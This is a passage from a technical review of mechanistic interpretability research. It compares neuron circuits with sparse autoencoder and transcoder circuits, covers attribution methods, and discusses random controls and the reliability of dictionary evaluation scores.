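The carried digit shows how much can depend on this choice. Mueller and colleagues first used pairs that differ in whether there is a one to carry but are otherwise as similar as possible, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. On these pairs, DAS seemed to find the carried digit in the middle layers of Llama. But in such pairs, the carried digit determines the tens digit of the answer. Swapping either one into the first sum changes 92 to 82, so the test can't distinguish them. Randomly chosen pairs can give different results for the two digits.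 For example, when the base is 17 + 25 and the counterfactual is 30 + 47, swapping the carried digit should give 32, while swapping the tens digit of the answer would give 72. On random pairs, the apparent success disappeared completely, which suggests that DAS had probably found the tens digit.

The type of ablation has a similar effect in the circuit track. On GPT-2's IOI task, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it searched for circuits using counterfactual values, 0.29 using average activations, and 0.30 using substitute values trained to do little harm. The benchmark then tested all three circuits by ablating with counterfactual values, which favoured the circuit found with the same kind of values. Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage. Because of it, the gap doesn't show which kind of ablation finds better circuits in general.

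A low score in the variable track may also arise because the method missed the variable or because the model doesn't use the hypothesised algorithm. Mueller and colleagues say the models may have no variable for the carried digit, or may store it in a form that linear features can't isolate. The methods' scores remain comparable because all the methods are tested on the same hypothesis, but if they all score poorly, the model may be the reason.

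## Neurons against learned dictionaries as the parts of a circuit

Many circuits in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark consist of attention heads and MLP blocks. These parts are too large to interpret, since a single block may respond to thousands of different things. Researchers who want an interpretable circuit can build it from the network's own neurons or from the latents of a learned dictionary. For several years most of them chose dictionaries, because single neurons in language models often fire on unrelated inputs. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. If that is right, a circuit of neurons should need far more parts than a circuit of latents that does the same job, and researchers can test this by counting the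 parts in each.

### The finding in favour of dictionaries

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, made the count on four sentence structures that test subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose a singular or plural verb.

| Structure | Prompt | Verb forms compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is, are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes, like |
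| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does, do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has, have |

Each prompt has a partner that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parent" for "The parents". Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention block outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a very small model. They estimated how much the preference between the two verbs would change if each latent took its value from the partner prompt, kept the latents with the largest effects, and set everything else to its average over the dataset. They then repeated the procedure with neurons.

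Fewer than 100 parts from SAEs explained most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

They also measured completeness, which tests whether anything important lies outside the circuit. It is 1 minus the "kill" measure of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, or in the same notation

completeness = (m(N∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Completeness is the share of the model's performance that remains after ablating the circuit, so the ideal value is 0. Suppose the performance metric m is 4 in the full model and 0 with everything ablated. A circuit that reaches 3.8 on its own has a faithfulness of 0.95. If the model still reaches 3 without the circuit, completeness is 0.75, and the researcher has missed a backup route. In Pythia, ablating a few SAE nodes removed the model's ability to do the task, while hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect.

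The dictionary also did better than neurons on a practical task, the case of professions and gender that Marks raised in the debate on SAE probes. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They found a circuit of 67 latents and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On data balanced by gender, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after further training. They gave up on doing the same with neurons because they could interpret essentially none of them. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose which 55 neurons to remove, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

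### The part of the activation that a dictionary misses

An SAE reconstructs an activation x imperfectly, so a circuit built on one has to deal with the remainder:

x = x̂ + ε

Here x̂ is the sum of the active latents and ε is the error term, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in Pythia. Marks and colleagues treated each error term as one more part that a circuit could include. With the errors included, the parts add up exactly to the original activation, but circuit size is hard to interpret because a latent and an error term each count as one part. A latent contributes one number along one direction, while an error term is a whole vector, with 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, and nobody knows what it represents.

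Leaving the error terms out has the opposite effect. The circuit then has to run on reconstructions alone, so any information the SAE lost is unavailable however many latents the researcher adds. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms of the residual stream, performance collapsed and never recovered to its former maximum. Removing those of the attention blocks and MLPs did less harm. They say that error terms cannot be fairly compared to neurons, and they plotted the results with and without them. Including the error terms makes the dictionary's circuits look misleadingly small, while excluding them sets a different and harder test, which is whether the dictionary covers everything the task needs. Neurons have no reconstruction error, so the problem doesn't arise for them.

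### Which numbers count as neurons

In this comparison, Marks and colleagues used "neuron" loosely to mean any single coordinate of an activation, whether or not a nonlinearity came just before it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by researchers at Transluce and Stanford, argues that earlier work therefore tested the wrong coordinates.

In most current models, an MLP works in two steps:

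h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

output = W_down h

The first step computes two vectors from the input x, applies SiLU to one of them, and multiplies the two entry by entry to give h. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. The second step, the down projection, mixes the entries of h into an output vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Earlier baselines used the coordinates of that output vector, whereas the Transluce team used the entries of h, which are neurons in the older sense.

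The coordinates of h are special because SiLU acts on each one separately. For example, a simpler function that sets negative numbers to zero turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates (√2, 0). The function leaves these unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The choice of axes before a nonlinearity therefore affects what the network computes, which creates pressure during training to align useful distinctions with those axes. Researchers call such coordinates a privileged basis. No comparable pressure acts on the output of the MLP, because later layers multiply it by matrices that could absorb a rotation.

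The down projection also spreads each neuron's activation across the output. If only one entry of h is active, the output is a multiple of one column of W_down, which is generally non-zero in all its coordinates (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). A computation that involves one neuron therefore looks, in the output, as if it involved thousands.

The team tested this on the same four agreement tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 pairs of prompts per task to find circuits and 40 to test them. It kept the parts with the highest attribution scores, set the rest to their average values, and measured the difference in logits between the two verbs. The same neuron at two token positions counted as two parts. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs, and had eight times as many features as the activation has dimensions.

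Switching from outputs to the entries of h made the circuits about 100 times smaller at similar scores. Some of the reduction might come from having more coordinates to choose from, but h has only 3.5 times as many as the output in this model. The same switch also made circuits about 100 times smaller in Gemma-2-2B, where the SAEs' dictionary size made little difference.

This also weakens the earlier conclusion about how interpretable neurons are. Crowdworkers rated Marks and colleagues' SAE latents as much more interpretable than neurons, but those neurons were coordinates of outputs and of the residual stream, and we have little reason to expect individual coordinates there to mean anything. The professions experiment has the same weakness, and repeating it with the entries of h would be a fairer test.

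### Changing the attribution algorithm

With the better coordinates, SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits. The remaining gap depended on how the researchers ranked the parts.

Measuring each part's effect exactly takes one run of the model per part, so researchers estimate effects from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one number changes slightly. The simplest estimate, attribution patching, multiplies the gradient by the difference between the part's values on the two prompts. This estimate can fail badly. Suppose the score rises one-for-one with a neuron's activation up to 1, then stays flat. The activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on its partner. The true difference in score is 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient at several points between the two values.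 Here the average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives the correct answer, 1. The method needs a separate backward pass for each point (ten in these experiments), and earlier work had found it noisy in deep models.

RelP, which the team developed at the same time as another group, takes a single pass. It computes gradients in a modified copy of the model that holds three quantities fixed at their values on the current prompt: the attention pattern, the number by which each normalisation step divides, and the factor by which SiLU scales its input. The copy gives the same output as the original on that prompt, but most of it is linear, so a gradient describes the whole effect of a change, not just the effect of a tiny one.

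The exception is the multiplication inside the MLP. If a neuron computes 2x × 3x = 6x², its value at x = 1 is 6. The gradient there is 12, so multiplying it by x gives 12, twice the neuron's value. RelP therefore halves gradients that pass through this multiplication. The scores in each layer then sum to the output. This property is also called completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit.

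With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, closing the gap with the SAEs trained on MLP outputs. RelP helped those SAEs only slightly and did not help the SAEs trained on the residual stream.

A comparison between neurons and dictionary latents can easily turn into a comparison of attribution algorithms. If an algorithm needs 2,000 neurons to form a good circuit, there may still be a circuit of 200 whose neurons it ranked poorly. The size of any circuit a researcher finds is thus only an upper limit on the size of the smallest one, and an algorithm that ranks latents well and neurons badly will make dictionaries look better than they are. The remedy is to try several algorithms on both kinds of unit and compare the best results. By that standard, neurons and latents are about equal here for the two algorithms tested, though a future algorithm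 might shrink either kind of circuit further.

The treatment of error terms strengthens the case for neurons. The team followed the earlier convention of counting an error term in an SAE circuit as a single part, just like a latent, even though it is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Neurons matched the SAEs despite this advantage.

The figure of 200 is not the number of neurons a model needs to complete the sentence. The circuits contain only MLP neurons and the attention blocks keep running, so the 200 neurons don't account for how information about the subject reaches the verb. Replacing ablated activations with their averages also preserves whatever the prompts in a task have in common. In a set of sentences built like "The secretaries near the cars", the ablated model still has the typical activations for such a sentence, and the circuit has to supply only the difference between singular and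 plural. Both points apply to SAE circuits too, so they don't bias the comparison.

The circuit also has too many edges for a person to inspect. The 1,000 top-ranked neurons can have about 500,000 edges between them, and the team needed roughly 100,000 of these to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

### Attribution graphs and the model they describe

An attribution graph built from transcoders describes a replacement model, in which transcoders replace the MLPs. Researchers can score the graph by running the replacement model or by intervening on the original. The results may differ because the two models can behave quite differently, as they did in Barez and colleagues' example of a cross-layer transcoder. A circuit could be perfectly faithful to the replacement model and still describe something the original doesn't do. To avoid this, researchers often add error terms that restore the original's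 activations on the prompt they are studying, but part of the explanation then passes through nodes nobody can interpret.

RelP's modified copy is also a replacement model, but the team used it only to rank neurons. They ran all the ablations on the original model, so any error from the linear approximation would have lowered the scores.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also repeats a study from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which used cross-layer transcoders on a Claude model. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers wrote 50 questions of this kind for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the attribution threshold. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them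 into six groups, which matched Anthropic's: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

They tested the groups by multiplying the neurons' activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups, all except the "state" group. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Changing one neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

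This is good evidence that neurons can expose an intermediate step the model never writes down, but weaker evidence that they work as well as transcoders for someone who doesn't yet know the answer. The researchers knew from Anthropic's study which six groups to look for, and they set aside 234 of the 257 neurons. They also chose the steering factor for each group separately. Steering random groups from the same graph, with the factor again chosen for each group, would show how much of the success comes from that choice. The two studies used different models, so they can't show which tool gives the better graph of the same computation.

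### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the two on the same models and found that many transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons.

To make the match, they first split each neuron in two. Write g for the reading that goes through SiLU and u for the other. When g is large and positive, the neuron's activation is close to

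g × u = ¼ [(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

The neuron's activation is strongly positive when g + u is large and strongly negative when g − u is large. These are two different directions in the input, so the neuron contains two detectors with opposite effects on the output. A researcher who treats them as one will think the neuron responds to unrelated things.

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They counted a latent as a neuron feature if its reading and writing directions both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3, neuron features made up 5.9% of the dictionary in the 1B model and 37.1% in the 27B model. Because they fire far more often than other latents, they accounted for 57.9% and 82.8% of all latent activations in those models. They were much rarer in early layers. In attribution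 graphs, they made up at least 40% of the late-layer nodes for all but one of the transcoders tested. This may partly explain why neurons and transcoders had produced such similar accounts of the Dallas question.

The remaining latents could be the valuable part, since they are what a dictionary adds. Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that most of them reflect the model's own computation. They compared each transcoder's Jacobian (the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input) with that of the MLP it imitates. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 both for all latents together and for the neuron features alone, but about 0.05 for the other latents. They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values and counted the latents that appeared in both.

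| Latents in the dictionary | Found in both runs | Of these, neuron features | Of these, other latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

They conclude that most of the latents a transcoder learns reliably are neuron features. That holds for the smaller dictionaries, where the share is 78% at the narrowest width, but at a million latents just over half of the repeated ones match no neuron. Across the table, the number of repeated latents that match no neuron grows fivefold while the dictionary grows 32-fold. That is slow growth, but it doesn't fit the idea that transcoders find nothing stable except neurons. Some of the instability may also come from training. Many latents in transcoders that keep the k largest strengths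 barely moved from their random starting directions, while most of the active latents in a JumpReLU transcoder did move.

The two researchers also revisited a result from Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which had reported that a model restricted to its strongest neurons does worse than one with transcoders, both at reconstructing MLP outputs and at matching the original model's predictions. The researchers found the same at first, but then trained one linear map per layer to correct the output of the neurons they had kept. With this correction, the neurons matched the original's predictions better than transcoders did, though they still reconstructed the MLP outputs much less well. This suggests that some of what a transcoder reconstructs has little influence on the model's behaviour. The comparison isn't quite even, because the linear maps were trained directly to match the predictions,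 while transcoders are usually trained only to reconstruct outputs. Fitting the same kind of correction to the transcoders would show how much this difference in training matters.

On Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 classification datasets, probes on neurons equalled or beat probes on transcoder latents in all eight cases tested. But transcoders did better at detecting very specific things. On 1,500 two-word phrases, the best latent's strongest activation in a large body of text fell on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron's almost never did. The neurons still had an average AUROC of 0.988 on those phrases, so a neuron can score high on detection while mainly representing something else. This is a reason for caution about the classification result too.

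### How much a single neuron means

In late 2026, Cammarata made a much more ambitious case for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that superposition was a misreading of the early evidence, and that a neuron that seems to have unrelated meanings usually started with one and gained the others from it. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and concedes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

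A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used each description to tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text, with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

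The second test is harder because the description has to work as a substitute for the neuron while the model runs. Random text is an easy contrast, so a description that mentions only Colorado would pass even if the neuron fires on just one Colorado town. None of these figures compares neurons with dictionaries. For that, the same agents would have to describe the latents of a transcoder for the same model and put those descriptions through the same tests.

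inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the sparsity figure comes from one model and leaves out an expert that is always active. Counting that expert, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. The post's own study asked how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the largest model, that is some 4,600 neurons in each of 62 layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about 64 per layer when comparing neurons with dictionaries, so their pruned models are a much rougher approximation than a 2.9% rise in loss would allow.

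The post also reports that in two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective. The post's first result shows that a full account of what a large model does on one token would be very long, even if every neuron had a perfect description. Neither result shows that the neurons lack clear meanings.

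### Neurons put to work

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tries single neurons as steering vectors, which no reply to AxBench had done before. Shone and Dunlap did the work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, which also supported Shabalin and Piotrowski. They trained nothing to choose the neurons. Instead, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose them using the passages on which each neuron fires most, its automatic description and its effect on the model's output.

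These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Keyword and similarity search are the fair comparison here, since they need no labels either. The classifier result agrees with what Kantamneni and colleagues found for SAEs. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, partly by comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the model before fine-tuning, which requires access to both versions.

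Choosing neurons by their output as well as their input seems to matter, as Arad and colleagues found for SAE latents. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look as if it has two unrelated meanings, and its automatic description doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

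### Equal size and ease of reading

Two circuits with 200 parts each can take very different amounts of work to understand. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily a language model could tell what a neuron or latent responds to. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents on the strongest activations, but noticeably harder across the whole range of activations. A circuit includes a neuron because of its effect on one prompt, where its activation may be moderate. A description based on the neuron's strongest activations may then be wrong for that prompt.

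Transcoders can sometimes resolve the ambiguity in such a case. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings are active in layer 22, and none is dedicated to red. Each transcoder latent at that layer combines two to four neurons, and some latents respond only to red. Judged by the number of parts, the neurons and latents are about equally good here, but the latents better show what the model is representing, if later layers use the combinations they reflect. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how often that happens.

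Circuit size also leaves out the effort needed to interpret descriptions. One of the top neurons in the Transluce circuit for "The secretaries near the cars" has an automatic description about the token "podem", a Portuguese verb form. The researchers had to look through its strongest examples to see that, with the opposite sign, it fires on plural subjects in English, which is probably its role in the task. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs better ways to group neurons and describe the groups. Researchers had hoped that learned dictionaries would do this grouping.

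## Random and known-answer controls for dictionary scores

To find out whether a dictionary groups neurons usefully, researchers need a measure on which a useless dictionary would score badly. Low reconstruction error with few active latents doesn't meet that standard. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues note in *SAEBench* (2025) that an infinitely large dictionary could, in theory, reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent at a time by storing them all, which would teach researchers nothing about the model. Their benchmark combines eight measures, and they used it to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs.

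| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a latent's description to pick out the texts on which it fires |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can classify texts by a named concept |
| Feature absorption | Whether a general latent, such as "starts with S", has gaps where a more specific one has taken over |
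| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one fact about a city and leaves the others alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and spares other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether ablating a few latents rids a classifier of an unwanted cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating the latents for one class harms only the probe for that class |

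SCR automates the experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed a profession classifier's reliance on gender. Simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of these tasks, so the benchmark is mainly useful for comparing SAEs with one another.

Better reconstruction did not reliably bring better results on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once, reconstructed slightly worse than the other designs at the same sparsity. They still ranked first or nearly first on five of the eight measures, and their lead grew with dictionary size. Several designs built mainly to improve reconstruction scored similarly to one another on the rest of the benchmark.

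A good score can even come from a defect. In the first version of their web post on the benchmark, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that the oldest design, the ReLU SAE, showed relatively little feature absorption. After they improved its training, it showed the most. They think the earlier result came from many of its latents never firing.

### Synthetic data with 3,200 known features

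A benchmark of this kind can show that one dictionary beats another even if both miss what the model represents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from features they had chosen. Each activation was a 100-dimensional vector, the sum of about 20 directions from a fixed list of 3,200 random ones. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so their settings matched the data. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

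When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latents across a batch of activations, recovered three of the 3,200 features. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each activation, recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter limit allows fewer alternative solutions.

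Real features differ greatly in how often they occur, so a second dataset had common and rare ones. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them very common. These percentages look worse than they are. The features' probabilities spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^−5.5 to 10^−1.2, so the most common share q of the features accounts for about

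1 − 10^(−4.3q)

of all the times that any feature is active. For q = 0.08 this is 55%, and for q = 0.43 it is 99%. A dictionary that has found only the commonest 8% therefore covers more than half of what happens in the data, and the features that TopK missed hardly ever occur. The first dataset is the stronger evidence against reconstruction as a score, because no such explanation is available there.

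In an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues report that reconstruction was a better guide to feature recovery on a third, more structured dataset from other researchers. With 20 active latents, TopK explained the most variance, followed by JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, and the methods ranked the same way on how well their directions matched the true features. So 71% explained variance doesn't show that a dictionary is good, but a difference in reconstruction at equal sparsity may still be some evidence of which dictionary is better.

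### Three partly random dictionaries

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained control SAEs, each with one part held at or near random values. If a score measures what an SAE has learned, the fully trained SAE should score clearly higher than these controls.

The frozen decoder control gives each latent a fixed random direction, while the encoder learns when the latent should fire. In the frozen encoder control, fixed random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only its threshold and direction. The soft-frozen decoder control lets directions change during training but keeps their cosine similarity with their random starting points at 0.8 or higher. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 74,000 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Causal editing is measured with the RAVEL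 test.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Interpretability | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | n/a | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | n/a | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's abstract compares the controls with trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The control scores for interpretability and causal editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, whose interpretability score is 0.88 in the body of the paper. The control score for sparse probing comes from the frozen decoder. No single control comes close to the trained SAEs on all three metrics, and the soft-frozen decoder trails them by 0.06 on probing.

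The causal editing scores also need a different zero point. Each score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first and about 1 on the second, so its average is about 0.5. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that baseline and the frozen decoder 0.05 above it, or about a quarter as much. In another set of runs at several sparsity levels, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the trained SAE roughly 0.72 to 0.74, so the frozen decoder's gain over the baseline was still at most about half the trained SAE's.

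On a deeper layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, every dictionary scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on the causal editing test. One of the Llama controls had failed to train. It explained none of the variance and its probes were no better than chance, but it still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. A near tie in these settings mostly shows that the editing test barely worked for any dictionary.

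Across the three layers, two SAE designs and five versions of the controls, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It did significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. The other 19 probing and editing results may be real ties, or three runs of each dictionary may have been too few to detect a difference. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reran SAEBench on one unchanged SAE with different random seeds. Single runs of the one-latent probing test had to differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the trained SAE's lead of 0.029 over the frozen decoder.

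### How random the controls are

"Random" is a generous word for the soft-frozen decoder. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and u any direction at right angles to it. The latent may move as far as

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

The squared length of d is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so up to 36% of that squared length can come from training. In the 2,304 dimensions of these activations, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. But a soft-frozen latent can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any direction, which is about the threshold Shabalin and Piotrowski used to count transcoder latents as copies of neurons.

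Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being free to line up exactly with a given feature is below 10^−315. The calculation is correct, but a latent can be useful without lining up exactly. Their experiment with tighter limits is a better reply. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, training can supply less than 10% of a latent's squared length, and the control still scored 0.681 on causal editing. With directions fully frozen, the score fell to 0.562. Allowing this small movement therefore closed three quarters of the gap between the frozen control and the trained SAE. Very little movement seems to be enough for this test, and that movement is learned.

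Sparse probing uses only the strengths of the latents, which the encoder computes, and an automatic description depends only on the texts where a latent fires, so neither uses the decoder's directions. The frozen and soft-frozen decoders both have fully trained encoders, so on these two scores the researchers were largely comparing one trained encoder with another. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control here, and it did worse. Its probing accuracy was 0.638, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE's average interpretability score was 0.90.

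These details weaken the claim that the controls match trained SAEs, but not the practical advice that follows from the study. Nearly random directions can also have an interpretability score of 0.88, so that score alone is not strong evidence for a dictionary's directions.

### What a failed control shows

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a study of 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. It had tested a great many spots without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general safeguard, which is to run the whole method B times on systems that can't contain the mechanism in question and compute

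p = (1 + number of control runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

When the researchers applied this test to sentiment probes on BERT, probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none could be distinguished from probes on 100 copies with random weights. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that the other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words, which a random network passes along.

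Likewise, a failed control for a dictionary shows only that a high score isn't evidence for what the control lacks. The trained dictionary may still have learned something that the score can't detect, or the control may have kept enough learned parts to do the task. A large dictionary can also score well by chance, since a few of 74,000 latents will match almost any concept. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, explicitly not as a verdict against SAEs.

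*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes some problems that correcting for the number of tests would not solve. Several incompatible explanations can fit the same data equally well. For example, four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance with quite different sets of features. More data of the same kind wouldn't help researchers choose between them. A score can also measure something other than what the claim is about, as when researchers cite probing accuracy as evidence about a latent's direction.

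The test takes little compute for probes but much more for dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs for about 12 hours on one A100 chip, so the twenty control runs needed for significance at the 5% level would take about 240 hours.

Another kind of control randomises the model instead of the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs had similar reconstruction and interpretability scores to SAEs for the trained models. As with the probes on BERT, information about single words may be enough to score well, because a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues recommend also measuring how abstract the latents are.

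Karvonen and colleagues ran the same control on Pythia-1B with their full benchmark, and the SAEs for the trained model generally scored much higher than those for the random model. TPP was the exception, but they warn against reading much into that result because TPP measures a drop in probe accuracy, and the probes on the random model were poor to begin with.

### How labelling choices move interpretability scores

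Researchers who compare interpretability scores across papers are also comparing the procedures that produced them. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four parts of the procedure: the collection of texts, the random draw of example texts for each latent, the language model that writes the description, and the description's wording. They scored about 250 latents per experiment in four ways. In simulation, a language model uses the description to predict how strongly the latent activates on each token. In detection, it picks out the passages on which the latent activates, much as in SAEBench. In fuzzing, it judges whether the right tokens are marked. Purity measures whether the latent's strongest activations fall on the concept described.

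Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

A value near 1 means a latent keeps its score when the procedure changes. A value near 0 means the differences between latents are mostly noise. The table shows the results for Apertus-8B, the larger of the two models.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
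|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.155 | 0.414 | 0.018 | 0.110 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.049 | 0.071 | 0.162 | −0.078 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.435 | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.289 |
| Wording of the description | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.267 | 0.849 |

Drawing new examples from the same texts changed the ranking of the latents. On every score but fuzzing, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Someone who uses those scores to pick the most interpretable latents for a circuit or a steering experiment is therefore choosing more or less at random. Comparing the descriptions doesn't reveal the problem, because they stayed similar even when the scores changed. Some of the variation between collections of texts may be genuine, since a latent for computer code would rarely activate on Wikipedia, but the scores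 also changed between two general collections of web text.

Van der Ben and colleagues found that these choices together accounted for more of the variance in scores than the design of the SAE did, on every score and both models. They conclude that published differences between designs may reflect the labelling procedure. That conclusion is stronger for individual latents than for whole dictionaries, because papers usually compare averages over hundreds of latents, where the noise in single latents largely cancels out. The ICC also falls when latents differ little in true quality, even if the noise is small. In Chanin's reruns, the average interpretability score of one SAE was so steady that a difference as small as 0.016 between two runs would be reliable.

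By that standard, the 0.02 lead of trained SAEs over the soft-frozen decoder is probably real, though small. A lead that small would not be reliable if the two had been scored by different procedures. On the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the average detection score ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 depending on the texts. Average scores can therefore be compared between dictionaries that went through the same procedure, but usually not across papers.

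### Whether interpretable dictionaries steer better

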